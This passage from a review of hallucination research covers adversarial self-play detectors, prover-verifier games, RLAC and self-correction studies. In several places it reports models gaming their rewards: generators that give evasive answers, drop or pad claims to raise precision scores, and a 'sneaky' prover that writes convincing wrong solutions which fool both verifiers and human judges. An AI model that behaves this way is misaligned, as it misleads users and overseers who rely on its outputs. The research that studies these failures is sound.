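Yang and colleagues therefore withhold the reward unless the answer passes at least one of two checks, which they call gates:

- The correct answer is missing. A program searches the text for HotpotQA's answer, and the original language model looks for other names for the same thing.
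- The text contains a name, date or similar item that appears in neither the question nor the passages.

If the passages never mention 1913, an answer with that year passes both checks. An answer with 1911 passes neither and earns nothing.

The generator then learned to cheat in another way, by avoiding the question. An evasive answer doesn't contain the correct answer, so it passes the first check without being false. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the question is what year a certain English chemist died. The evasive reply names him as William Crookes and says only that he was active in the mid-19th century. The generator now loses a full point for each evasion or refusal. Refusals are identified by typical phrases, and the original language model identifies evasions.

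These checks are rough. If an answer gives the right year but invents a reason for the prize, it passes neither check unless the invented reason includes a new name or date, so the detector gets no practice on this kind of error. But a faithful answer could pass the second check by abbreviating a name that the passages spell out.

Yang and colleagues tested the safeguards on 500 answers from each version of the generator, reading ten by hand:

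| Version | Unfaithful, of ten read | Average reward | Kept for training, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safeguards | 9 | 0.288 | 91 |
| No penalty for trivial answers | 7 | 0.333 | 277 |
| No checks | 0 | 1.000 | 500 |

Ten is a very small sample. It is enough to show that the checks matter, since chance is very unlikely to produce a difference between zero and nine. But the difference between seven and nine could easily be chance, so the evidence for the penalty is weak. Nine out of ten is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Because the detector trains on these labels, it would be useful to know whether a tenth or a third of them are wrong.

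The average reward of 1.000 is puzzling, because with ten runs the formula allows at most 0.9. Perhaps the versions without checks also lacked the rule that an answer earns nothing if the detector never catches it. That would have made cheating easier than it is under the published formula.

### Results on faithfulness

On RAGTruth, the reasoning detector improved in each of three rounds. The figures below are averages over three tasks (answering questions, summarising news and describing structured data), and the detector is based on Qwen2.5-7B:

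| Detector with reasoning | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on human labels, no self-play | 79.6 | 63.1 | 70.1 |
| Self-play, round 1 | 77.1 | 69.9 | 72.9 |
| Self-play, round 2 | 77.5 | 70.8 | 73.8 |
| Self-play, round 3 | 77.2 | 72.4 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4o | 68.3 | 83.1 | 74.5 |

Self-play improved the detector by reducing misses, though it slightly increased false alarms. The trained detector and GPT-4o have almost the same F1, but GPT-4o finds more of the unfaithful texts and is wrong in nearly a third of its objections. Matching GPT-4o's F1 is impressive for a model of this size, though GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is no longer a strong standard.

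Nearly three quarters of the gain came from the structured-data task, where F1 rose from 72.2 to 81.4. On question answering, the only task the detector practised during self-play, F1 rose from 69.7 to 71.1. The skill evidently transfers to other tasks, but it is unclear why self-play helped least on the task the detector practised.

The version without reasoning did better throughout. It scored 78.9 before self-play and 80.5 after one round, and a Llama version went from 77.3 to 78.4. Someone who only wanted the best detector would leave out the reasoning, and self-play would add one or two points over training on human labels.

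RAGTruth also supplied the detector's first training examples, so a broader test is more informative. LLM-AggreFact combines eleven sets of claims from different fields, and its score averages the F1 for faithful and unfaithful claims. Yang and colleagues used a smaller model here, Qwen3-4B, and added a control in which the generator stayed frozen:

| Detector | LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---|
| Before self-play | 82.5 |
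| Self-play, round 1 | 83.8 |
| Self-play, round 2 | 84.4 |
| Frozen generator, round 1 | 83.3 |
| Frozen generator, round 2 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 |
| FaithLens | 86.4 |

The detector trained by self-play scored lower than FaithLens, which is about twice as large and learned partly from explanations written by a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Self-play needed no such teacher, and it raised the detector's score on eight of the eleven sets. The largest drop, from 93.5 to 88.1, was on the set taken from RAGTruth, so the detector seems to have lost some skill on familiar material while improving elsewhere.

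In the first round, training the detector against the frozen generator improved it by 0.8 points, compared with 1.3 for self-play. Any reasonable supply of invented falsehoods would probably have helped at that stage. In the second round, the detector trained against the frozen generator fell far below its starting point, although the amount of training was the same. Yang and colleagues conclude that the gains over several rounds come from the generator adapting.

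These results are good evidence that repeated training against an unchanging generator can harm a fact-checker, but weaker evidence that an adversary is the best remedy. The drop of almost ten points looks like training breaking down, and more varied falsehoods, for instance from several models, might also have prevented it. The scores also lack error ranges, which matters for a gain as small as the 0.6 points in the second round.

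All these results concern faithfulness to the passages, not truth. The game uses HotpotQA's correct answers to check whether the generator has really written a falsehood, although Yang and colleagues describe it as free of external supervision. Without this check, the generator goes back to writing true answers.

### Mathematical errors

Mathematics is an easier subject for this kind of game because a program can compare a final answer with the answer key. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used such a game to train a critic that judges single steps of a mathematical solution. The generator rewrites a correct step to include a subtle mistake. The critic is given the problem, the earlier steps and the new step, and classifies the new step as correct or incorrect.

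An answer key doesn't cover individual steps, so Chen and colleagues tested how each rewritten step affected the final answer. Another language model, the solver, finished the problem several times from the original step and several times from the rewritten one. The rewritten step counted as wrong only if the solver succeeded at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the rewritten version. If the critic then caught the mistake, it received +1 and the generator received −1. If the critic missed it, the rewards were reversed. The generator also received −1 if its step didn't count as wrong.

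That is a stricter requirement than the checks in Hallucination Self-Play, but it would still count a true statement as an error if the statement led the solver to fail. The solver's test still mattered. When Chen and colleagues stopped penalising steps that failed it, only 12.1% of the generator's rewritten steps were errors by this standard, fewer than the 21.5% before any adversarial training.

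On ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions in which people have marked the errors, the critic's average score rose from 70.8% to 76.8% in the first round and to 77.7% in the second. On another collection, PRM800K, the first round made the critic more likely to object to both correct and wrong steps. It caught 86.1% of the wrong steps, up from 74.2%, but accepted only 59.4% of the correct ones, down from 67.8%. After the second round it caught 76.9% of the wrong steps and accepted 74.8% of the correct ones, both higher than before the first round.

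By the second round, the critic was much stronger than the generator, which fooled it in only 13.2% of games. Training on those games lowered the critic's ProcessBench score from 76.8% to 72.0%. When Chen and colleagues instead paired the generator with the older critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time, training raised the score to 77.7%.

This resembles the collapse with the frozen generator. In both experiments, training on falsehoods that were mostly too easy made the critic worse. Chen and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible cause. In practice, the method seems to require keeping the opponents evenly matched. The reward in Hallucination Self-Play partly builds this in by favoring answers that the detector catches occasionally but rarely.

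Chen and colleagues also used the finished critic to check other models' solutions one step at a time. When the critic rejected a step, the model wrote a new one, up to five times. This raised Qwen2.5-32B's score from 78.0% to 83.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 problems. On the harder AIME 2024, the same model improved from 14.4% to 17.7%, but a DeepSeek model that already reasoned at length fell from 53.8% to 52.6%.

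### Prover-verifier games

A critic that scores well on a collection of existing errors may still fail against a generator trained specifically to fool it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, although their main aim was to make a generator's solutions easier for people to check. They call the generator a prover and the critic a verifier.

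One language model, the generator, solves school mathematics problems with known answers. Its instructions assign it either a helpful or a sneaky role. It gets the highest reward for solutions that the critic rates as convincing and that are correct in the helpful role or incorrect in the sneaky role. In each round, a new critic trains on solutions from all the earlier rounds, and then the generator trains against that critic.

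The game is meant to produce two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful generator solves the problems correctly and the critic accepts its solutions. Soundness means that the critic rejects every incorrect solution that any generator of the same kind could produce. This is a much stronger requirement than a high score on a test set, because it covers attacks that nobody has tried yet. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game reaches both properties at equilibrium, but real training is not guaranteed to do so.

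Training new attackers against the finished critics gave an approximate measure of soundness. Attackers generally needed more training to fool critics from later rounds, and they had more trouble with larger critics. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a critic with a hundredth of the generator's pretraining compute. A critic with a thousandth remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fourth round.

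When the critic was as large as the generator, it no longer became more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a generator can more easily simulate the mistakes of a critic so similar to itself, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. The same problem could affect Hallucination Self-Play and SPC, in which both players start from the same model. Their critics got better at detecting existing errors, but neither group trained a new attacker against its final critic, so the improvements don't show that these critics would withstand a generator trained further to exploit their weaknesses.

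In the human tests, contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. As the rounds went on, they judged the helpful generator's solutions more accurately and the sneaky generator's less accurately, though the second result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Training against a small critic thus seems to teach the generator to deceive people as well. Yang and colleagues warn that someone could misuse their generator to write falsehoods that are hard to detect.

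Training the helpful generator to be clear also made it less accurate. It solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoid it by using separate models to solve problems and explain the solutions. They train a solver only for correctness and then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's solutions so that a small critic can check them, while a sneaky translator receives the correct answer and writes a convincing solution that reaches a different answer.

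In Kim and Lee's experiment, the solver was right 57.0% of the time, and 56.9% of the answers were right after translation. The ordinary game reached only 22.3% with the same small model. Kim and Lee note that this may be partly because its generator couldn't reason before writing the solution. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They call the translator "faithful" when it keeps the solver's answer, even a wrong one, which is unrelated to faithfulness to a document.

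Factual text has no answer key, so applying any of these games to it requires another way to check what the generator writes. A mathematics problem has one final answer and a HotpotQA question has a short one, so a program can usually check whether the generator has written a falsehood. But even a four-sentence biography contains about ten claims, and a generator can falsify any of them while leaving the rest intact. The validator then has to find evidence about that claim, and its mistakes become wrong labels in the critic's training data.

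## Training a generator against a critic that looks for its errors

A biography has no single correct version to grade it against, but a program can look up any one of its claims. *RLAC* ("reinforcement learning with adversarial critic") uses this to train a generator against a critic. The critic picks a claim in the generator's text that it rates as probably false, and a validator looks the claim up in Wikipedia. Training rewards the critic if the claim is false and the generator if it is correct. Wu and colleagues released the method in November 2025 and presented a fuller version at the ICLR conference in 2026. Hallucination Self-Play used a similar contest to improve the critic, but *RLAC* aims to make the generator more accurate, which makes it the clearest trial of the adversarial idea on factual writing.

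### Checking one claim instead of all of them

Give each claim c in a text a value R(c), which is 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if it is false. The text is free of errors only if every claim has the value 1, which is the case when the product of the values is 1:

R(c₁) × R(c₂) × … × R(cₙ) = min over c of R(c)

The product of the values equals their minimum because every value is 0 or 1. In the Curie biography, nine claims have the value 1 and "She won it in 1913" has the value 0, so the product and the minimum are both 0. But the minimum depends only on the claim with the lowest value, so anyone who knew which claim that was could look it up and ignore the other nine.

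Wu and colleagues leave the search for this claim to the critic, which turns the problem into a game:

max over generators, min over critics: average of R(c)

The generator writes the text and the critic picks a claim c from it. The game has the same minimax form as a GAN, but R(c) depends on the information in Wikipedia about the claim, not on whether the text resembles other texts.

The saving grows with the length of the text. Wu and colleagues count about 17 claims in a four-sentence biography and about 30 in an eight-sentence one. Checking every claim also tends to count the same mistake several times. A program might split a sentence about the Hong Kong performer Aaron Kwok into "is a singer", "is a Hong Kong singer" and "is a renowned Hong Kong singer", all of which would be wrong if he weren't a singer.

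A critic can replace the full check only under three conditions. The critic must pick a false claim whenever the text contains one, the validator's verdicts must be right, and training must reach an equilibrium, where neither the generator nor the critic could do better by changing its strategy alone. None of these conditions holds exactly, but a weak critic does much less harm than a bad validator.

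### A training step

With Marie Curie as the subject, one round of training goes like this:

1. The generator writes ten biographies. Suppose some date the chemistry prize to 1911 and others to 1913.
2. The critic reads each biography with its sentences numbered. It returns a reason, the number of a sentence and the suspect claim in at most eight words, such as "She won the chemistry prize in 1913". It has no documents and works from memory.
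3. The validator first checks that the sentence really makes this claim. Otherwise the critic could win by inventing a false claim and attributing it to the generator.
4. The validator then looks the claim up in Wikipedia, using the procedure from FActScore. If the claim is false, the biography becomes a bad example. If the complaint fails, the biography becomes a good one.
5. Preference training with DPO makes the generator more likely to write the good biographies than the bad ones. It also makes the critic more likely to produce the complaints that the validator confirmed than those it rejected.

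In the experiments, the critic made four complaints about each biography, and a biography apparently passed only if none of them was upheld. With 120 people to write about, each round took 4,800 lookups.

The generator has no access to Wikipedia or the correct date. It can learn to write 1911 only if some of its ten drafts already contain that year. If nine drafts give 1913 and the tenth omits the year, the tenth will probably be the good example, and the generator learns to leave the year out.

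### Results on biographies

Wu and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on biographies of 120 people and tested them on 50 others. In each case the critic started as a copy of the generator. They compared the game with two other ways of training. FactTune-FS, an earlier method, checks every claim in every draft and prefers the drafts with higher factual precision. ArmoRM is a reward model and looks nothing up. These are the results for Qwen3-8B with eight-sentence biographies:

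| Training | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Factual precision | Lookups in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | – |
| Reward model | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | – |
| Every claim checked | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Critic picks the claims | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The 50 test people did not appear in the training game, so the generator can't have learned facts about them from it. Training instead changed which claims the generator included. The average biography shrank from 34.5 claims to 27.4, with 8.9 fewer incorrect claims and 1.8 more correct ones.

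The reduction in lookups is the stronger result. The game needed 5.7 times fewer lookups than the full check here, and 4.4 times fewer with four-sentence biographies. But the game also requires training and running a critic as large as the generator, and the lookup counts don't include that computation.

The advantage in precision is less certain. Wu and colleagues repeated the 4B experiment three times, and precision averaged 0.831 for the game and 0.793 for the full check, each with a standard deviation of about 0.016. That difference would be meaningful if it held up in more runs, but three runs are few, and the 8B models were only 0.022 apart.

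The method also worked on another subject and another model. On short texts about medical conditions, it raised the factual precision of Qwen3-4B from 0.909 to 0.955, compared with 0.945 for the full check, and halved the number of errors. On biographies, Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern as the Qwen models. But all the tests used encyclopedic text on Wikipedia topics, written by models far smaller than the leading ones.

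A more serious limitation is that FActScore both supplied the verdicts in training and graded the finished models. If FActScore tends to accept certain vague claims, the generator can raise its score by making more of them. The full check had the same advantage, so its comparison with the game is fair. The reward model never trained on FActScore's verdicts, which may partly explain its lower score.

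Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, separated training from grading somewhat better. They trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning, without an adversarial critic, and checked its claims with a fast version of VeriScore, a method that verifies claims through web search. They tested the final model with the original VeriScore, which runs on different models but follows the same procedure, so the separation is only partial. Factual precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1% on average over six sets of prompts.

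### When the critic misses errors

Suppose the critic finds the one false claim in a biography 30% of the time. Then 70% of flawed biographies get the same reward as flawless ones. The average reward is still 0.7 for a flawed biography and 1 for a flawless one, so training pushes the generator toward accuracy, but more slowly and with more noise than with a perfect critic.

Even a critic that picked claims at random would give a useful signal, because the generator's average reward would exactly equal the text's factual precision, which FactTune-FS computes by checking every claim. The Curie biography, with a factual precision of 90%, would pass nine times out of ten. Misses do lasting damage when they are systematic, as with a critic that always accepts 1913.

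A perfect critic would cause trouble at the start of training. The untrained 8B model made about twelve false claims per eight-sentence biography, so a perfect critic would reject nearly every draft, leaving hardly any good drafts for DPO to pair with bad ones. In practice, the method depends on a critic that lets some flawed texts through.

Late in training, the validator still rejected about 60% of the critic's complaints, so only about 40% pointed to a real error. The finished 4B generator made 4.84 false claims per biography on average, so almost every biography contained an error for the critic to find. A critic picking claims at random would have been right about 18% of the time, because that is the share of the generator's claims that were false. If the 60% figure comes from the same 4B models, the trained critic did roughly twice as well as chance.

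Wu and colleagues give an example of how the critic improved. A biography of the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud said that she was the first woman to lead a Friday prayer in a major American mosque. Before training, the critic objected to the opening sentence, denying that she was a prominent scholar based in the United States. After training, it objected to the claim about the mosque, because the prayer took place in a church hall in New York.

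### When the validator is wrong

Wu and colleagues tested how much the game depends on its validator by replacing the validator's verdicts with random ones. The 4B model's factual precision ended at 0.607, slightly below the 0.619 it started from. The drop is too small to prove that random verdicts reduce precision, but they clearly didn't improve it.

Real validators make more systematic errors. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) had two people independently judge 300 claims that VeriScore had labelled. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. It often rejects true claims because it treats claims without evidence as false.

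Measured precision also depends on the evidence used to check claims. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search, precision fell by about twenty points. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

Wu and colleagues' game also uses Wikipedia as evidence, and such errors could do more damage there than in a test. Training rewards the critic for complaints that the validator confirms, including complaints about true claims that Wikipedia does not mention. The critic can therefore get better at finding gaps in Wikipedia, and the generator then learns to avoid true but poorly documented details. The generator's FActScore would rise as a result, because the metric would have counted those details as errors.

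### Whether training reaches an equilibrium

At the ideal equilibrium, a generator able to write flawless biographies would always do so. Training stopped well short of this, as the 8B model still averaged three false claims per biography after its last round. Its factual precision first fell from 0.653 to 0.641 and rose only once the critic had improved. Wu and colleagues attribute the initial drop to the critic still raising minor or mistaken objections.

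Under this ideal, a text that makes no claims would count as flawless because it contains no false ones. Nothing in the objective prevents the generator from saying less and less. In these experiments, the only limit was the instruction to write four or eight sentences, which the generator could follow while claiming very little.

### Frozen and co-trained critics

Wu and colleagues also trained the 4B generator against a critic that stayed as it was:

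| Qwen3-4B, eight sentences | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Critic that keeps training | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |

The frozen critic led to slightly higher precision, but the difference of 0.008 is well within the variation between runs. The number of claims differs much more. With the frozen critic, the generator stated fewer correct facts than it had before training. With the co-trained critic, it made 4.9 more claims than with the frozen one, and 78% of the extra claims were correct. Someone who wants an informative biography would probably accept some extra errors to get more correct facts, though a reader who cares only about avoiding errors might not.

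Wu and colleagues conclude that the generator learned to evade the frozen critic. Late in training, the validator rejected 81% of the frozen critic's complaints, compared with about 60% for the critic that kept training. The two generators had almost the same share of false claims, so a difference in accuracy doesn't explain the gap. By the end, the frozen critic seems to have been hardly better than chance.

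It is unclear how much the critic's skill contributes, because a critic that ended up near chance still produced a generator with the same factual precision. Much of the saving in lookups may come from checking only a few claims per draft, regardless of which ones. Wu and colleagues' ablations don't include the natural control, a critic that picks claims at random.

The game produced a similar pattern in programming, where the critic proposes an input that should make the generator's program fail. Over three rounds, the share of a frozen critic's inputs that exposed a real fault fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while a co-trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The generator improved modestly, from solving 91.5% of the problems in a standard test to 92.1% with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the co-trained one.

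Stronger evidence against frozen critics comes from mathematics. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to solve problems without an answer key. The model answers each problem many times, and its most common answer becomes the provisional solution. When fewer than 40% of the answers agree, the same model, acting as a verifier, checks the most common ones. When at least 60% agree, the provisional solution is usually right, so the method also uses it to train the verifier.

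Li and colleagues then froze the verifier while the generator kept learning. The verifier's error rate rose above 35%, whereas it fell with joint training. On AIME 2025, the model's score rose from 7.8% to 18.2% with joint training, but only to 9.8% with the frozen verifier.

The verifier in this experiment helps the generator rather than competing with it, so the result supports training the critic along with the generator but doesn't show that the two have to be opponents.

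### Gaining precision by saying less

The problem with the generator trained against a frozen critic is common. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models trained for accuracy learned to give very brief or uninformative answers. Rewarding models for making more claims lengthened the answers again, but also produced the lowest accuracy of the variants on three tests, including FActScore.

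The arithmetic of the rewards explains much of this. Chen and colleagues use a slightly altered form of factual precision, correct claims / (all claims + 1), which gives a text with more claims a higher reward if the precision is the same. The Curie biography can then change in several ways:

| Version | Correct claims | All claims | Plain precision | Altered precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written, with 1913 | 9 | 10 | 0.900 | 0.818 |
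| Last sentence deleted | 8 | 8 | 1.000 | 0.889 |
| Only the year deleted | 9 | 9 | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| Year corrected to 1911 | 10 | 10 | 1.000 | 0.909 |

Under plain precision, all three changes count the same, and adding a doubtful claim to an otherwise correct text can lower the score but never raise it. The same is true of Wu and colleagues' objective when the critic is perfect. Under the altered version, a generator choosing between the last two rows does better by giving a year if its chance of being right is above 90%. That is still a strict standard, but it rewards the generator for including claims that are very likely to be right.

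Chen and colleagues tried adding rewards for detail and for relevance. The relevance reward depends on whether a language model prefers the new answer to one from the untrained model. The last column below shows how often GPT-4o, which took no part in training, preferred the trained model's answers:

| Reward | Precision | Correct claims | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
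| Altered precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| With detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| With relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Rewarding detail improved both factual measures but made the answers worse, because the generator began to pad them with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked the model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration lawyer, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed correct facts about immigration law. Wu and colleagues rely on counts of correct and incorrect claims, which can't detect this kind of padding.

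These problems make independent tests important. In the first broad one, Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five methods of training for factual accuracy, including Chen and colleagues', and applied them all to Llama-3.1-8B. None reproduced its published results in full, and none clearly improved on the untrained model when all were tested the same way. The method with the highest precision on biographies reached 37.4%, against 35.1% for the untrained model, by giving one-sentence answers that contained 0.4 correct claims on average, compared with 12 in the untrained model's answers.

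The test doesn't refute these methods. Amatya and colleagues trained each model only once and with smaller budgets than the original teams. They ran Chen and colleagues' method for a tenth of the published number of steps. Wu and colleagues' game was not among the five methods tested. Still, the results are a reason for caution about any method whose gains nobody else has repeated.

### Critiques that correct the text

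In Wu and colleagues' game, the generator learns only which drafts passed, so the critic's written reasons have no direct effect on it. *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) makes fuller use of what a critic writes. Its critic, FenCE, judges each claim against documents from a search engine, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph, and explains its verdict.

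FenCE is a version of Llama3-8B trained on claims that people had labelled. The labels came without explanations, so Xie and colleagues had a larger model write explanations and kept only those that led to the same verdict as the human label. On a version of LLM-AggreFact with ten sets of claims, this training raised the model's balanced accuracy from 66.4% to 74.7%, close to GPT-4's 75.3%.

When FenCE rejects a claim, the program prompts the generator to judge whether the claim is factual, without showing it any documents. If the generator answers "true" or "false", it rewrites the claim using the critique. If it answers "unknown", it deletes the claim. In the Curie biography, the generator changes 1913 to 1911 if it answers "true" or "false", and deletes the date if it answers "unknown". Xie and colleagues delete the "unknown" claims because earlier research had found that training a model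 to state facts it has barely learned can make it hallucinate more. FenCE then scores the original and revised drafts, and the generator trains on the best ones and on pairs of better and worse drafts.

For Llama3-8B, the share of correct claims in biographies rose from 51.0% to 65.4%. Correct claims rose from 17.8 to 20.4 per response, and errors fell from 17.2 to 10.8. These scores are not comparable with Wu and colleagues' because the starting models and the evidence differ. The test used the same three tools for evidence as the training did.

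Comparisons within the experiment show what each part contributed:

| Training of Llama3-8B | Correct claims |
|---|---|
| FactTune-FS, with the untrained model as critic | 58.5% |
| FactTune-FS, with FenCE as critic | 60.9% |
| With false claims corrected | 64.4% |
| With unfamiliar claims deleted instead of corrected | 65.4% |

The better critic added 2.4 points, and the corrections added another 3.5. Giving the generator improved drafts therefore helped more than judging its own drafts more accurately. Deleting unfamiliar claims added only one point.

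FenCE stayed fixed while the generator trained. This seems to have done no harm, probably because Xie and colleagues prepared the training material only once, so the generator had no later rounds in which to adapt to the critic's weaknesses. But a fixed critic can't adapt as the generator's errors change, which is the main attraction of an adversarial game. The method also requires checking every claim.

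The trained generator wrote less about obscure people and refused more often to write about them, but it wrote more about famous ones. A total count of claims would not show this difference. Leaving out a date that the model can't recall reliably is an improvement, but the Curie biography gets worse if it omits a prize that the model can recall reliably.

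## Self-critique and the need for outside evidence

The simplest way to improve a language model's draft is to ask the same model to find mistakes and revise it. This self-critique requires no further training, second model or search engine. But the model checks the draft using the same knowledge that led to the errors.

### Why a model might catch its own mistakes

It isn't obvious why a model would make an error that it can recognise. The case for self-critique assumes that checking an answer is easier than producing one, that the first draft doesn't use all the information the model has, and that the model can act on its own criticism without spoiling what was right.

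Whether these premises hold depends on the kind of error. Suppose a model writes that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1913. The error is a slip if the model gives the correct year, 1911, in 80% of its answers to a direct question, and a firm false belief if it gives 1913 in 80% of them.

In some fields, checking an answer is clearly easier than producing one. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, compare this with complexity theory, where verifying a solution can be much easier than finding one. One of their tests is a logic puzzle in which the model must set variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. Nine variables allow 512 combinations, but a critic can refute a wrong answer by pointing to one clause that fails.

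Dates are different because a model without a source can check a year only by recalling it, which is also how it wrote the draft. Suppose its drafts give the right year 80% of the time, and a program asks for the year again and always uses the new answer. This corrects most of the wrong years but replaces some of the right ones with wrong ones, and the final text is still right 80% of the time.

A program can improve accuracy by asking a model the same question five times and taking the most common answer. If the five answers are independent and each is right 80% of the time, the most common answer is right 94% of the time. But if the model tends to give the same false answer and is right only 20% of the time, the same procedure lowers its accuracy to 6%.

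When a model makes a slip, it knows more than its draft shows. But if it firmly believes something false, it has no better knowledge to draw on, and acting on its self-criticism can do harm. For example, if a model believes that an event happened in 1913 when the right date is 1911, one draft in five may happen to say 1911, and the model will usually change it to 1913.

### Models that criticised their own summaries

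Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on human examples to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. They trained the same model on both tasks, so the critic and the generator had the same knowledge.

They first tested whether the critiques helped people. A person had planted a flaw in some of the summaries. Reviewers found it 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with eight critiques by the model. The share of their objections that were valid hardly changed (73% without help and 71% with it), so the critiques didn't mislead them much.

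Larger models could also use their critiques to improve their own summaries, while small models gained little or nothing. Using critiques worked better than asking directly for a better summary only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. This did about as well as writing eight new summaries and keeping the best-rated one, which took roughly the same computation. Rewriting the summary eight times without critiques may have worked even better.

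Saunders and colleagues also looked for a gap between a model's ability to detect flaws and its ability to describe them. They compared two ways of choosing between two summaries. In the first, the model estimated how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. In the second, it wrote a critique of each, and people judged how serious the valid criticisms were. The estimates led to better choices than the critiques did, and the gap was no smaller in larger models.

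Saunders and colleagues infer that the models had relevant knowledge that their critiques didn't express. A model might rate the Curie biography as probably flawed but criticize a sentence that has no error. But the estimates could also have relied on superficial clues such as writing style. The critiques did better than the estimates on addition and reading-comprehension problems, so the gap is not a general property of language models.

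In these experiments the critic could read the text that the summary was about, so it didn't have to check facts from memory.

### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tried to make checking from memory work by turning the draft into separate questions. For the Curie biography, the method goes like this:

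1. The model writes the biography, including "In 1913 she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry".
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test its claims, such as "When did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry?"
3. It answers each question in a fresh prompt that doesn't contain the draft.
4. It compares the answers with the draft and writes a new version. If it answered 1911, it can change the year or drop the claim.

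Step 3 matters because a model tends to repeat what is already in its prompt. If it can see the draft, the 1913 there makes it more likely to answer 1913 again. The wording of the question has a similar effect. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions, and in their examples ChatGPT tended to agree with a stated fact whether or not it was true.

They tested several versions of the method on biographies by Llama 65B. The last two columns below are approximate, because they come from multiplying the average number of claims by the average score:

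| Method | FActScore | Claims | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Questions answered with the draft visible | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Each question answered separately | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| The same, with an explicit comparison step | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The best version removed about half the errors and lost only about half a correct claim per biography. Explicitly comparing the draft with the answers helped more than hiding the draft did. This suggests that noticing contradictions between the two is a separate task, which the model does better when prompted to do it directly.

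Dhuliawala and colleagues also used questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" Only about 17% of the names in the model's lists were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the separate checking questions correctly. Checking is easier here because the question supplies the name, whereas producing the list requires the model to recall names by birthplace. The method raised the share of correct names from 17% to 36%, but removed about a third of the correct ones.

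The checking question about the date of Curie's prize requires the model to recall the same fact it needed for the draft. The method can still help if the surrounding text caused the mistake, but if the model has firmly learned the wrong date, it will give 1913 both times. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes the same criticism of the method's use in engineering, where it may "unknowingly validate incorrect responses". Dhuliawala and colleagues also acknowledge this limit. In their comparison, PerplexityAI, which could search for information, did better on very rare facts.

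### When self-correction made answers worse

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) got a much less favourable result in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Their models answered a question, reviewed the answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. The tests were GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday matters) and HotpotQA without its passages.

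Earlier studies had reported large gains from this procedure, but they had used the answer key to decide when to stop. Huang and colleagues ran it both ways:

| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds, no answer key | With answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
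| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

Using the answer key to decide when to stop means that correct answers are never revised, so accuracy can't fall. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question. Starting from GPT-3.5's first answers, a program that made up to two random guesses among the remaining options, and stopped when a guess matched the key, would reach about 88%. GPT-3.5's 89.7% is therefore hardly evidence of self-correction.

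Without the answer key, the models were bad at choosing which answers to keep. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three quarters of the time, and when it changed one, it went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right.

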